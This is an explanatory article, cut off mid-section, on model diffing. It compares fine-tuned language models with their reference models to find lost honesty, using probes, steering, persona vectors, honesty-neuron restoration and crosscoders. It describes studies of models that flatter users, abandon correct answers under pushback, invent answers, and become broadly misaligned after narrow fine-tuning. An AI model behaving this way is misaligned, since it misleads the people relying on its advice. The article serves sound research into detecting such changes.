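# Comparing a Fine-Tuned Language Model with Its Reference Model to Find Lost Honesty

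## The two models and what it means to lose candor

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller, narrower set of examples, usually to fit it to a task or a tone of voice. Model diffing is the study of what that training changed. It compares the internal activity, outputs or weights of the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning, with those of the fine-tuned model. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread the rest. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) draw that parallel and suggest that a diff could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its public release.

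That is a conjecture, and judging it requires some idea of what a loss of honesty looks like inside a model. Honesty here means candor, which is saying what one takes to be true, including when that means admitting ignorance, disagreeing or stating unwelcome facts. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user contrary to the evidence or the model's own knowledge.

Suppose a founder asks a model that advises small businesses about a plan to sell meal kits for $9 that cost $11 to make and deliver. The reference model replies that each kit loses $2 and that more customers will only increase the losses. The company behind the service then fine-tunes the model on conversations that clients rated highly. The fine-tuned model calls the same plan bold and well thought out, and proposes a launch date. The company did not intend to train a flatterer, but clients gave good news higher ratings, and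 that can be enough to produce one. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models hold on to answers in conversation, cites earlier work that traced sycophancy in commercial assistants partly to human raters who rewarded agreement.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. With h for the vector at one token, each layer performs the update

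new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

where the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. An activation, in what follows, is the vector at a given layer and token. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) dissects has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so every token of the founder's plan yields 32 vectors of that length, one after each layer.

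After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last token into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses the last position because only that position has access to the whole input. Exponentiating and normalizing the scores gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "unprofitable" scores two points above "bold" as the next token, the model is about seven times as likely to produce "unprofitable". If fine-tuning then shifts the gap by four points toward "bold", the model becomes about seven times as likely to produce "bold" instead.

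Because layers add to the stream, information that one layer has written stays there unless another layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A model can therefore carry a fact through many layers without the fact ever affecting the text it produces.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer reads, computes and writes. Activations change with every text; weights stay fixed once training ends. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. For an original weight matrix W₀, the customized matrix is

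W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so that their product has the full size of W₀ but few independent numbers behind it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds nearly 17 million weights, a correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000. The pair B and A is the LoRA adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the usual procedure: B starts at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing at the first step of training, and afterwards the developer can merge the product into the original weights at no extra running cost. The difference between the two models is then exactly BA in each adapted matrix, and anyone who holds both models can get it by subtraction. Knowing what those numbers do is another matter.

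There is a fairly intuitive reason why such a small correction is enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* contrasts the tens of trillions of tokens used in a leading model's original training with the smaller datasets and narrower range of behavior involved in later training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) goes further and hypothesizes that fine-tuning mostly reweights or refocuses behavior the model already had. This is encouraging for model diffing, since a small change should be easier to understand than a whole model. It is less clearly good news for finding lost candor, because if the adviser could already both flatter and criticize, customization may only have shifted the balance between the two, which is harder to spot than a new behavior.

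### Features, dictionaries, probes and steering

Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so reading activations one number at a time does not work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the hypothesis that has replaced this approach: models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a model has far more of these directions than the space has dimensions, which works as long as few are active at once. A feature is a direction that represents a recognizable concept or tendency, which might be "this business loses money" or "the user wants encouragement."

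A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone having to name them first. It is a small two-layer network that rewrites each activation as a handful of active entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from those entries. Each entry is called a latent, rather than a feature, because it need not match any feature the model uses. The rebuilding loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. They also report that dictionaries trained on general web text tend to lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats have them. Latents for breaking bad news to a founder could easily depend on the training data in the same way.

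A probe is a simpler tool. It is a classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labeled examples, so researchers must choose the property beforehand. It also picks up correlations, so it can read a property that the model may not use. Steering tests whether the model uses a property by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its behavior changes. A common way to get the direction, used in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), is to average the activations over examples that show a behavior and subtract the average over examples that do not. If w is the resulting direction, steering replaces the activation h with h + αw, where a positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α suppresses it.

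### The parts of candor

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge, or recognizing what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, or conveying that knowledge faithfully. In experiments, a model is usually said to "know" something if it gives the right answer when nobody is pressuring it.

A model can know something about itself without expressing it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines a model of classical Chinese whose internal statistics could in principle support an admission of uncertainty, but the model never puts these signals into words on its own. The paper concludes that training on human feedback has to build the link between the two. This is one unusual model, but if admitting ignorance does depend on a link that training installs, further training can presumably damage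 it. Right-or-wrong grading creates a standing incentive for such damage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and colleagues that this grading rewards confident guessing, because an abstention scores the same as a fabrication.

A model can also lose candor partially, by stating a problem but obscuring it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often surround a correction with affirmation and hedging, and that crowdworkers may then perceive the reply as neutral or even affirming. For example, if an adviser opens with praise for a founder's vision and doesn't mention margins until the ninth sentence, it has technically disclosed the loss, but the founder may miss it.

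The remaining part of candor is keeping a correct answer when the user pushes back. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80 percent of items, depending on the model and the wording. The paper warns that these rates also depend on how firmly a model held its answer, because it changes the answer when the user's influence outweighs that firmness. A customized model could therefore change its answers less often than its reference model only because its answers became firmer, while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

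A model can also change its answer without losing candor. *Not One Belief* finds that empty challenges break correct answers and do not repair wrong ones, so giving way appears only to do harm. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that a challenge does help a model correct itself if the model may reason before answering, so the two results may differ partly because of how much reasoning the reply allows. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that when a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, models more often sided with the source. Some of what looks like deference to the user may therefore be deference to whatever the prompt asserts.

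Praise needs separate treatment because the business adviser could concede every figure and still gush. In the 2025 paper, Vennemeyer and colleagues used simple arithmetic and factual questions to look for directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. In early layers the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). By layer 25 their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. In models from two families, steering one of the three behaviors left the others nearly unchanged. The separation may be less clean than these results suggest, since Room to Reconsider cites an analysis in which a sycophancy direction also suppressed agreement with users who were right. Still, the results mean in practice that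 a model can get worse on one of these behaviors without getting worse on the others.

### Four ways to lose it inside the model

Suppose the adviser has stopped telling founders that their plans lose money. Training could have caused this by adding a feature, such as a tendency to praise whatever the client proposes. Ideally, a diff would then show a direction that the customized model has and the reference model lacks. But the reference model may already have had the tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study of the open model OLMo-3 in which a sycophancy direction appeared very early in the original training and passed unchanged into the finished assistant. Older behavioral results conflict. One team found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, but a rerun on OpenAI's base models found little or no such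 agreement.

A feature can also disappear. For example, the reference model might have a direction for "this person is mistaken and should hear it" that has no counterpart in the customized model. The phrase "lost honesty" most naturally suggests this kind of change. A method that lists only what the customized model gained would miss it, because the feature exists only in the reference model.

A feature can also weaken. The adviser might still object to a plan that breaks the law but no longer object to one that only loses money. Both models then contain the feature, but it activates less strongly or less often in the fine-tuned one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues from reasoning models that training may mostly teach a model when to use mechanisms it already has. It also argues that methods that sort features into shared and model-specific ones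 can miss this kind of difference.

Finally, the feature may survive intact but stop affecting the output. The middle layers still compute that $9 is less than $11, but the later layers produce praise anyway. *Room to Reconsider* cites several studies in which the correct answer often remains readable in intermediate layers while the model gives in to the user. Experiments on fine-tuned models that stopped admitting ignorance likewise find that the models still represent the limits of their knowledge. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites another study in which the correct answer became harder to read from the hidden layers as the source of the wrong suggestion became more authoritative. Where the knowledge does survive, a comparison of middle-layer activations could show almost no difference even though the behavior has changed completely. The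 difference would appear closer to the output, in the late layers or the logits.

### Why compare at all, and who can

The alternative, testing the customized model's behavior directly, can miss problems. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* points out that an evaluation can expose only what its designers were looking for and knew how to measure. For example, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, scored replies by how far their praise exceeded what the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning and in 0.3 percent of replies to chemistry questions. A company that tested its adviser only on chemistry, or only on whether it accepts false arithmetic, would miss the overpraise in moral reasoning and release the model.

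In a diff, the auditor runs both models on some body of text without first choosing what to look for, collects the largest differences, and only then interprets them. The Google DeepMind team had an automated auditor chat with Gemma-2-9b and with a version that other researchers had trained to assume the user is female. The auditor never found the planted assumption. Without being told to look for it, though, it found that in safety-critical conversations the original identified itself as an AI and stated its limits, while the fine-tuned version offered support without the disclaimer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two other methods on a Gemma model with the same planted assumption, and both missed it too, reporting real side effects of the training instead. An unprompted comparison can therefore find a lost habit of honesty, but it can just as well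 miss the change that mattered most. It also depends on how honest the reference model is. If that model already flattered founders, the two models will agree and the diff won't show the flattery.

Who can run a comparison depends on the method. Methods that compare activations or weights require both models' weights. The original developer has these, and so does anyone who customizes a model with downloadable weights. A business that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service usually has neither set and would need the developer to run the comparison. Some methods need only logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Kocher and colleagues subtract the reference model's logits from the customized model's, which requires only that the two share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* uses the same two sets of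 scores to exaggerate the difference while the model generates text, so that rare behavior appears more often. The Google DeepMind auditor only needs to chat with both models, so even the adviser's owner could use it if the reference model is still available. However, the owner could not tell from the replies alone whether the customized adviser could no longer detect that the plan loses money or had only stopped mentioning it.

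## Experiments that look for honesty and sycophancy by name

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a reference model and a fine-tuned one to learn why the fine-tuned model had stopped admitting ignorance. They knew which trait they were looking for and had labeled examples of it. An auditor running an open-ended diff has neither advantage, so anything that was difficult in this study will probably be harder for the auditor.

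### Ignorance that the model represents but does not admit

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions that take several steps to answer. They did this once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. They then tested the model on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises, and found it much more likely than before to make up an answer. Two observations persuaded them that fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's ability to identify questions it can't answer, despite this result.

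One was how quickly honesty recovered. They trained the damaged model further on examples that teach it to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise be wrong, and its honesty rebounded sharply after about 60 gradient steps (updates of the weights). Relearning the whole boundary between known and unknown should take longer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because such training partly just teaches the model to refuse more overall, which it could learn quickly whatever it represents inside. Their main results include the same kind of training as a baseline. It raises the F1 score on FalseQA, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model flags with the share of its flags that are right, from 56.5 to 68.6. But the gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrinks from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points.

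Shi and colleagues got better evidence from probes, which they trained at each layer of the fine-tuned model to separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions. The probes did this well at every layer. Probes trained on the reference model worked nearly as well on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so the signal had survived in roughly the same directions. The result held for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. The conclusion is that fine-tuning left self-knowledge largely intact but damaged self-expression.

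A probe could pick up the odd wording that questions with false premises often have. Both models process the same words, so this cue would remain after fine-tuning whether or not either model uses it to detect gaps in its knowledge.

Two other studies make it more plausible that what a model represents as true can differ from what it says. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after developers trained them to be assistants. They extracted a "truthfulness direction" by contrasting true and false statements. This direction was very similar before and after, and moving it from one model to the other still changed whether the model treated statements as true. The direction that governs refusal changed substantially, and the earlier model's refusal direction had little effect in the later one. They also swapped activations between runs on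 true and false statements to find where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts, and the resulting maps for the two stages correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Training a model to be an assistant seems to change what it represents as true much less than how it acts on it.

The other study, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), used Chinese Qwen models that withhold politically sensitive facts. The researchers fine-tuned them for honesty and, as a control, on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The control also produced high honesty scores, but when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores stayed close to where they started. General instructions are unlikely to have taught the models the censored facts, so the facts were presumably already in the models, and the source of the training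 answers determined whether the models would state them. This matters to anyone who customizes a model, because two datasets with the same prompts can have very different effects on candor.

### Restoring honesty, and whether that locates it

If fine-tuning damages only a model's ability to express ignorance, partly restoring the old weights might repair it. Shi and colleagues based Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration on this idea. The method requires the weights of both models, 128 labeled honesty examples, and 128 examples of the new task. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix.

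The method begins by scoring every neuron twice, on the honesty examples and on the task examples:

s = average of (∂L/∂w)²

L is the model's error on an example, and ∂L/∂w is the slope of that error with respect to the neuron's weights. The score is an entry of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter. It is justified by an approximation: near a minimum of the honesty error the slope is about zero, so a change δ in the weights raises the error by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If fine-tuning changes all weights at random and by similar amounts, the expected damage from each neuron is proportional to its Fisher score. Real fine-tuning does not change weights this way, and a later step of the method depends on some layers changing more than others, so the score is best treated as a rule of thumb.

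The two scores give each neuron a priority:

r = s(honesty) × log( s(honesty) / s(task) )

A neuron that scores 4 on honesty and 1 on the task gets about 5.5, while one that scores 4 on both gets zero, because reverting it would hurt the task as much as it helped honesty. The method keeps the top half of the neurons in each matrix as candidates.

Then comes the step that most resembles a diff. For each layer the method measures how far fine-tuning moved the candidates:

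d = ‖(W − W′) ⊙ M‖ / ‖W ⊙ M‖

W contains the reference weights, W′ contains the fine-tuned weights, and the mask M excludes everything except the candidate neurons. The method resets the candidate neurons to their reference values in the 40 percent of layers with the largest displacement. Since the candidates are half of the neurons in each layer, this resets 20 percent of the parameters.

The reverted neurons now sit next to neurons that kept their fine-tuned values, and the mismatch costs some of the recovered honesty. The last step therefore adds a correction to the reverted weights. Each neuron k that keeps its fine-tuned value contributes

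c(k) = (w(k) fine-tuned − w(k) reference) / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ × column k of H⁻¹

In this formula, H describes the curvature of a different quantity, the squared distance between the outputs of the repaired layer and the reference layer on the honesty examples. The correction pulls the repaired layer back toward the reference model's behavior on those examples.

The repair takes under four minutes and barely affects task performance, with HotpotQA accuracy falling from 30.65 to 30.30 percent. According to the paper's summary, the method recovers about a third of the honesty lost in fine-tuning, across several tasks and model families. The ablations provide a separate check on whether the method has found where honesty is located in the model. The table gives averages over five honesty benchmarks for the HotpotQA model; the first row averages the separate scores that Shi and colleagues report.

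| Treatment | F1 | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| Revert random neurons | 54.2 | 23.0 |
| Revert selected neurons | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| Revert random neurons, then compensate | 65.4 | 36.3 |
| Revert selected neurons, then compensate | 72.8 | 42.6 |

Without compensation, selecting neurons rather than choosing them at random raises F1 by almost 12 points. With compensation, random neurons reach 65.44 and selected ones 72.84, so random neurons achieve nearly two thirds of the improvement over the untreated model. The proportion is about the same in a second model, fine-tuned on medical exam questions. Compensation uses honesty examples to reproduce the reference model's computations, and it can apparently do much of that through whichever neurons are available. The method changes a fifth of the model and works fairly well on a random fifth, so it has not located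 honesty in any strong sense.

The F1 scores also make the repair look somewhat more effective than it is. If half the questions in a benchmark are unanswerable, a model that declares every question unanswerable scores about 67. On FalseQA, the benchmark that supplied the probe results, the repaired model scores 68.3, but its refusal gap falls from 23.3 to 17.6 points, so it distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions less well than before the repair. The gap widens on the other four benchmarks, by more than 20 points on two of them, so the repair does help overall.

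The most important finding for model diffing still holds, which is that the direction for "this question has no answer" is present in both models. A crosscoder, a dictionary that researchers train on both models at once, could therefore classify the feature as shared, and an auditor who looked only for missing features would report no loss. To catch the change, the auditor would have to compare how each model's replies depend on the feature. When the feature is strongly active, the reference model should usually admit that the question has no answer, while the customized model would not. This check is easy once the auditor has thought of it and has a set of unanswerable questions.

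### Where sycophancy arises inside a model

A model faces a similar conflict when the answer it would give on its own differs from the one the user wants. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on multiple-choice exam questions with and without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the suggested answer was always wrong. With the line included, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. These rates include questions a model would have got wrong anyway. Some of the agreement is therefore not really a loss of candor, because the model was following a suggestion on a question it could not answer.

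Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers where the model begins to favor the user's answer. This method applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the activations of earlier layers, showing which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correct and incorrect answers score about the same through the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the model shifts toward the correct answer if the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, and toward the user's answer if the prompt includes it. The overall token probabilities of the two runs diverge sharply only after that. The paper describes this as two stages, a shift in the preferred answer and then a deeper change in representation.

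"Overridden" may be the wrong word for this. When the prompt includes the opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer, so there is no visible preference for a later layer to override. But the logit lens only shows information that already points toward output tokens, and a trained probe might still find the correct answer in the same layers.

Wang and colleagues tested causation with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another to see whether the output changes accordingly. Moving activations from neutral runs into opinion runs reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36 percent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 percent. But they patched at layer 32, the model's last layer, where they locate the peak divergence (elsewhere the paper puts it around layer 23). Swapping the last layer's output is close to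 swapping the answer itself, so the experiment confirms that late activations determine the reply but doesn't show where the deference came from.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model dropped a correct answer from those in which it kept it. A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6 percent accuracy at layer 15. That figure should be discounted somewhat because the example conversations include the model's second reply, which often contains an apology, and the probe could be detecting the apology.

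Steering showed more clearly than probing which components affect sycophancy. Steering a small set of middle-layer heads away from the sycophancy direction cut the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7 to 25.0 percent, and Gemma's from 40.7 to 34.4 percent. The same intervention on the feed-forward layers or the residual stream did much less, even though probes there were highly accurate. Steering the heads in random directions also lowered Llama's share to 42.7 percent, so about a third of its improvement came from disturbing the heads, regardless of direction. The influential heads attend mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apologetic phrases. This fits the late shift that Wang and colleagues saw, if middle layers bring in the disagreement and later layers turn it into an answer.

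The most useful result for a diff in Genadi and colleagues is that steering Gemma along the truthfulness direction made it more accurate but did not stop it from giving in. Steering along the sycophancy direction did the opposite. The two directions were weakly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. An auditor who monitored only truthfulness, and found it as stable as Du and colleagues did, would learn little about whether the customized model keeps its answers when challenged.

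An attempt to repair sycophancy shows that one small set of neurons does not account for all of it. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder and a probe to choose the roughly 3 percent of feed-forward neurons most predictive of sycophancy, and retrained only those. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement with the user's views fell from about 91 to 50 percent on questions about language technology and from 90 to 50 percent on philosophy, where 50 percent is neutral. On politics, it rose from 50 to 80 percent. The model also became slightly more willing to accept delusional statements. Someone who tested the model only on philosophy, before and after retraining, would have concluded that the sycophancy was gone.

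### Persona vectors

The methods so far need a labeled dataset for each trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 to get a direction from little more than a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For sycophancy, the researcher writes instructions that tell the model to agree with the user regardless of correctness, and opposite instructions that suppress this behavior. The model answers the same questions under both. A second model judges each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that don't show the intended behavior. The persona vector v at a given layer is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, taken over the tokens of the remaining answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and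 five phrasings of the instruction, or 100 answers per trait, which is a small number by the standards of the field.

With the vector in hand, comparing two models takes one subtraction and one projection. Run both on the same prompts, average their activations, and compute

shift = (mean activation, customized − mean activation, reference) · v / ‖v‖

A positive result means that fine-tuning has moved the model toward sycophancy, at least as this vector defines it. The method is appealing because nobody has to score the customized model's replies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes the original work as showing that persona vectors both predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. It also gives a reason to expect large shifts. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code gave broadly misaligned answers to 50 percent of evaluation questions, compared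 with zero for models trained on secure code. *Where is the Mind?* explains that the reference model already contains these behaviors, and that moving it along a persona direction is easier than teaching it only the narrow task.

The measurement assumes that a vector represents the same thing in both models, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted usable vectors from OLMo-3 within the first 0.22 percent of its original training, and early vectors still steered the finished assistant. A business that fine-tunes an assistant changes it far less than the training between those two stages did.

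But successful steering is only weak evidence that a vector captures a trait. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet steering with them still worked. *Playing Devil's Advocate* finds that directions for doubtful or scrutinizing characters also reduce sycophancy, though researchers extracted them without any sycophancy data. Unlike the direction built for sycophancy, they also preserve accuracy when the user is right. So fine-tuning could make a model more deferential by weakening something like skepticism, and the projection onto the sycophancy vector might measure only part of that change.

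The projection tracks behavior better for some traits than for others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested it with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, that called for each trait at five levels of intensity. Persona scores generally rose with the requested level, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination. That is discouraging for detecting lost candor, because a model that fails to admit ignorance invents an answer instead. Fine-tuning may be a harder case still, because its data seldom states the trait outright as these prompts did.

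Two studies of the same OLMo-3 model show that a weaker response to steering does not mean a model has become more candid. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the sycophancy vector's effect fell when the developers applied preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses, and fell slightly more in the final stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured behavior over the same stages. From the end of supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, to the final model, sycophancy rose on all three of their benchmarks, by 7.4 points for abandoning correct answers, 13.9 for echoing the user's opinions and 2.9 for socially motivated validation. The results are compatible because the first study measured how far a vector can push the model, while the second measured how sycophantic the model is without steering.

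### How ordinary fine-tuning moves the trait

Yang and colleagues tested three open model families after every training stage and found that supervised fine-tuning alone had already produced at least 92 percent of the preference-trained model's sycophancy score in all nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in only four of them. This matters because most businesses customize models through supervised fine-tuning, while many papers attribute sycophancy to human preferences. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), for example, presents evidence that training on human feedback makes models more indifferent to truth. Human preferences may still have influenced Yang and colleagues' results indirectly, because much of the data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves.

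In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning increased one kind of sycophancy and reduced another. The social sycophancy score, which covers emotional validation and avoiding direct guidance, rose from 52.9 to 83.9 percent, while the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell from 78.4 to 60.5 percent. A single sycophancy score would have averaged a large loss of candor with a moderate gain.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. They built a sycophancy direction from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model picks answer A or B. To get the direction, they subtracted the activations at the letter that disagrees with the user from those at the letter that agrees. They tested it by steering the models on open-ended prompts. A strong positive push raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 23.0 to 49.5 in one model and from 21.5 to 41.8 in another,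 but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo-3. Finally, they ran the training examples through each model and projected the activations onto the direction. Supervised and preference data scored about equally per example in two of the three families. However, the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were supervised.

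A business could use this method to screen its client conversations before training on them, but the direction seems to capture warmth along with deference. The highest-scoring examples tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad" and to describe named people, while dry factual text scored lowest. If the direction does capture warmth, the method would flag a customer-service model that only became friendlier, and it might miss an adviser that endorsed every plan in a flat, businesslike tone.

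Training can also shift sycophancy when neither the data nor the reward contains any flattery. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice arithmetic with user hints that were right only some of the time. Correct answers earned reward regardless of the hint, yet sycophancy still changed. The paper predicts this change with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. Here reward replaces reproductive success, so following the user spreads if answers that do so happen to earn more reward. The prediction came within 0.033 of the change measured on 512 arithmetic questions with wrong hints, but making it required the researchers to measure sycophancy during arithmetic training.

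### Traits that were not on the list

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) compiled 53 traits from psychology, education and AI research, including sycophancy, hallucination, excessive validation, premature reassurance and epistemic humility. They extracted a vector for each trait in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and sorted the traits by how the models responded to steering. A trait is natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if it starts below 70 and steering raises it by at least 10 points, and intractable if steering fails or no usable vector can be extracted.

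Sycophancy was steerable in both models, and epistemic humility was natural in both. This is a problem for finding lost honesty, because the habits that fine-tuning might remove are those the reference model already shows, and adding the vectors for these habits barely changes its behavior. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction, so their work doesn't show whether the humility vector would detect a decline. It also doesn't establish whether the overall classification of traits stays the same after fine-tuning.

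Extraction can also fail. The reference model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write examples of an "evil" persona, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant that ranks finishing the task above honesty and consent, and it worked in the reference model too. An auditor comparing two models should therefore try to extract each trait from both, since the fine-tuned model may produce examples that the reference refuses to write.

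The effects of steering different traits also do not always add up. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along two trait vectors at once, 40 of 171 pairs suppressed both traits. Fine-tuning presumably shifts many traits at once, so projecting onto each trait separately could mispredict the combined behavior. The full procedure takes around 13 GPU-hours per trait, although a screen based on unsteered answers reproduces about 90 percent of the classifications with a small fraction of the compute.

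Even the list of 53 traits leaves out telling a client that a plan loses money and putting the bad news where the client will notice it. The business adviser could lose both habits and still score well on humility, because it would admit that it doesn't know next year's price of chicken. Someone could add these two traits now, but only because they already know about them from this example.

An auditor who drops the list and reads whatever changed may not recognize sycophancy from the labels on the features. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers in steps, three toward more sycophancy and three toward less, and kept the sparse autoencoder latents in Llama-3.1-8B that rose steadily with each step. These latents track sycophancy by degrees, whereas a single persona vector gives only one blended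 score. Some already had automatically generated labels, including "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages" and one that described list markers in German and Russian. Bohacek and colleagues knew these latents tracked sycophancy because they had graded the answers for it beforehand. An auditor who saw the same labels in a list of differences between two models would most likely take them for a change in formatting.

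## Crosscoders and how they separate shared from model-specific features

An auditor who has no list of traits to check needs a method that finds differences before anyone names them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed crosscoders partly for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with a single dictionary. Each latent has one activation per token, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. If only one model uses a concept, the other model's direction for it should shrink to almost zero, so an auditor can look for concepts that were added or lost by comparing the lengths of the two directions.

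### One dictionary for two models

Researchers run both models on the same text and record the activations at the same layer. Let h₀ be the reference model's activation at a token and h₁ the customized model's. The crosscoder computes one number for each latent j from both of them:

f(j) = max(0, e₀(j)·h₀ + e₁(j)·h₁ + b(j))

Training sets the encoder vectors e and the offset b. Most latents end up at zero on any given token. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same numbers f(j), but with a different direction d for each model:

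rebuilt h₀ = Σ f(j) d₀(j) + c₀

rebuilt h₁ = Σ f(j) d₁(j) + c₁

The constants c are offsets. Training minimizes the two rebuilding errors plus a charge for using latents, known as the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖h₀ − rebuilt h₀‖² + ‖h₁ − rebuilt h₁‖² + μ Σ f(j) (‖d₀(j)‖ + ‖d₁(j)‖)

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and μ sets how heavy the charge is.

The penalty produces exclusive latents because it adds the lengths of the two directions. A seemingly equally natural alternative is to join the directions into one long vector and penalize its length. For a latent with a customized direction of length 4 and a reference direction of length 1, dropping the reference direction lowers the summed penalty from 5 to 4, but lowers the long-vector penalty only from 4.12 to 4. The sum therefore pushes much harder to eliminate a short direction, which is useful when that direction is noise but a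 problem when it carries real information.

### Sorting latents by length

The standard way to sort latents is the relative norm difference, which compares the lengths of a latent's two directions:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d₁‖ − ‖d₀‖) / the larger of the two)

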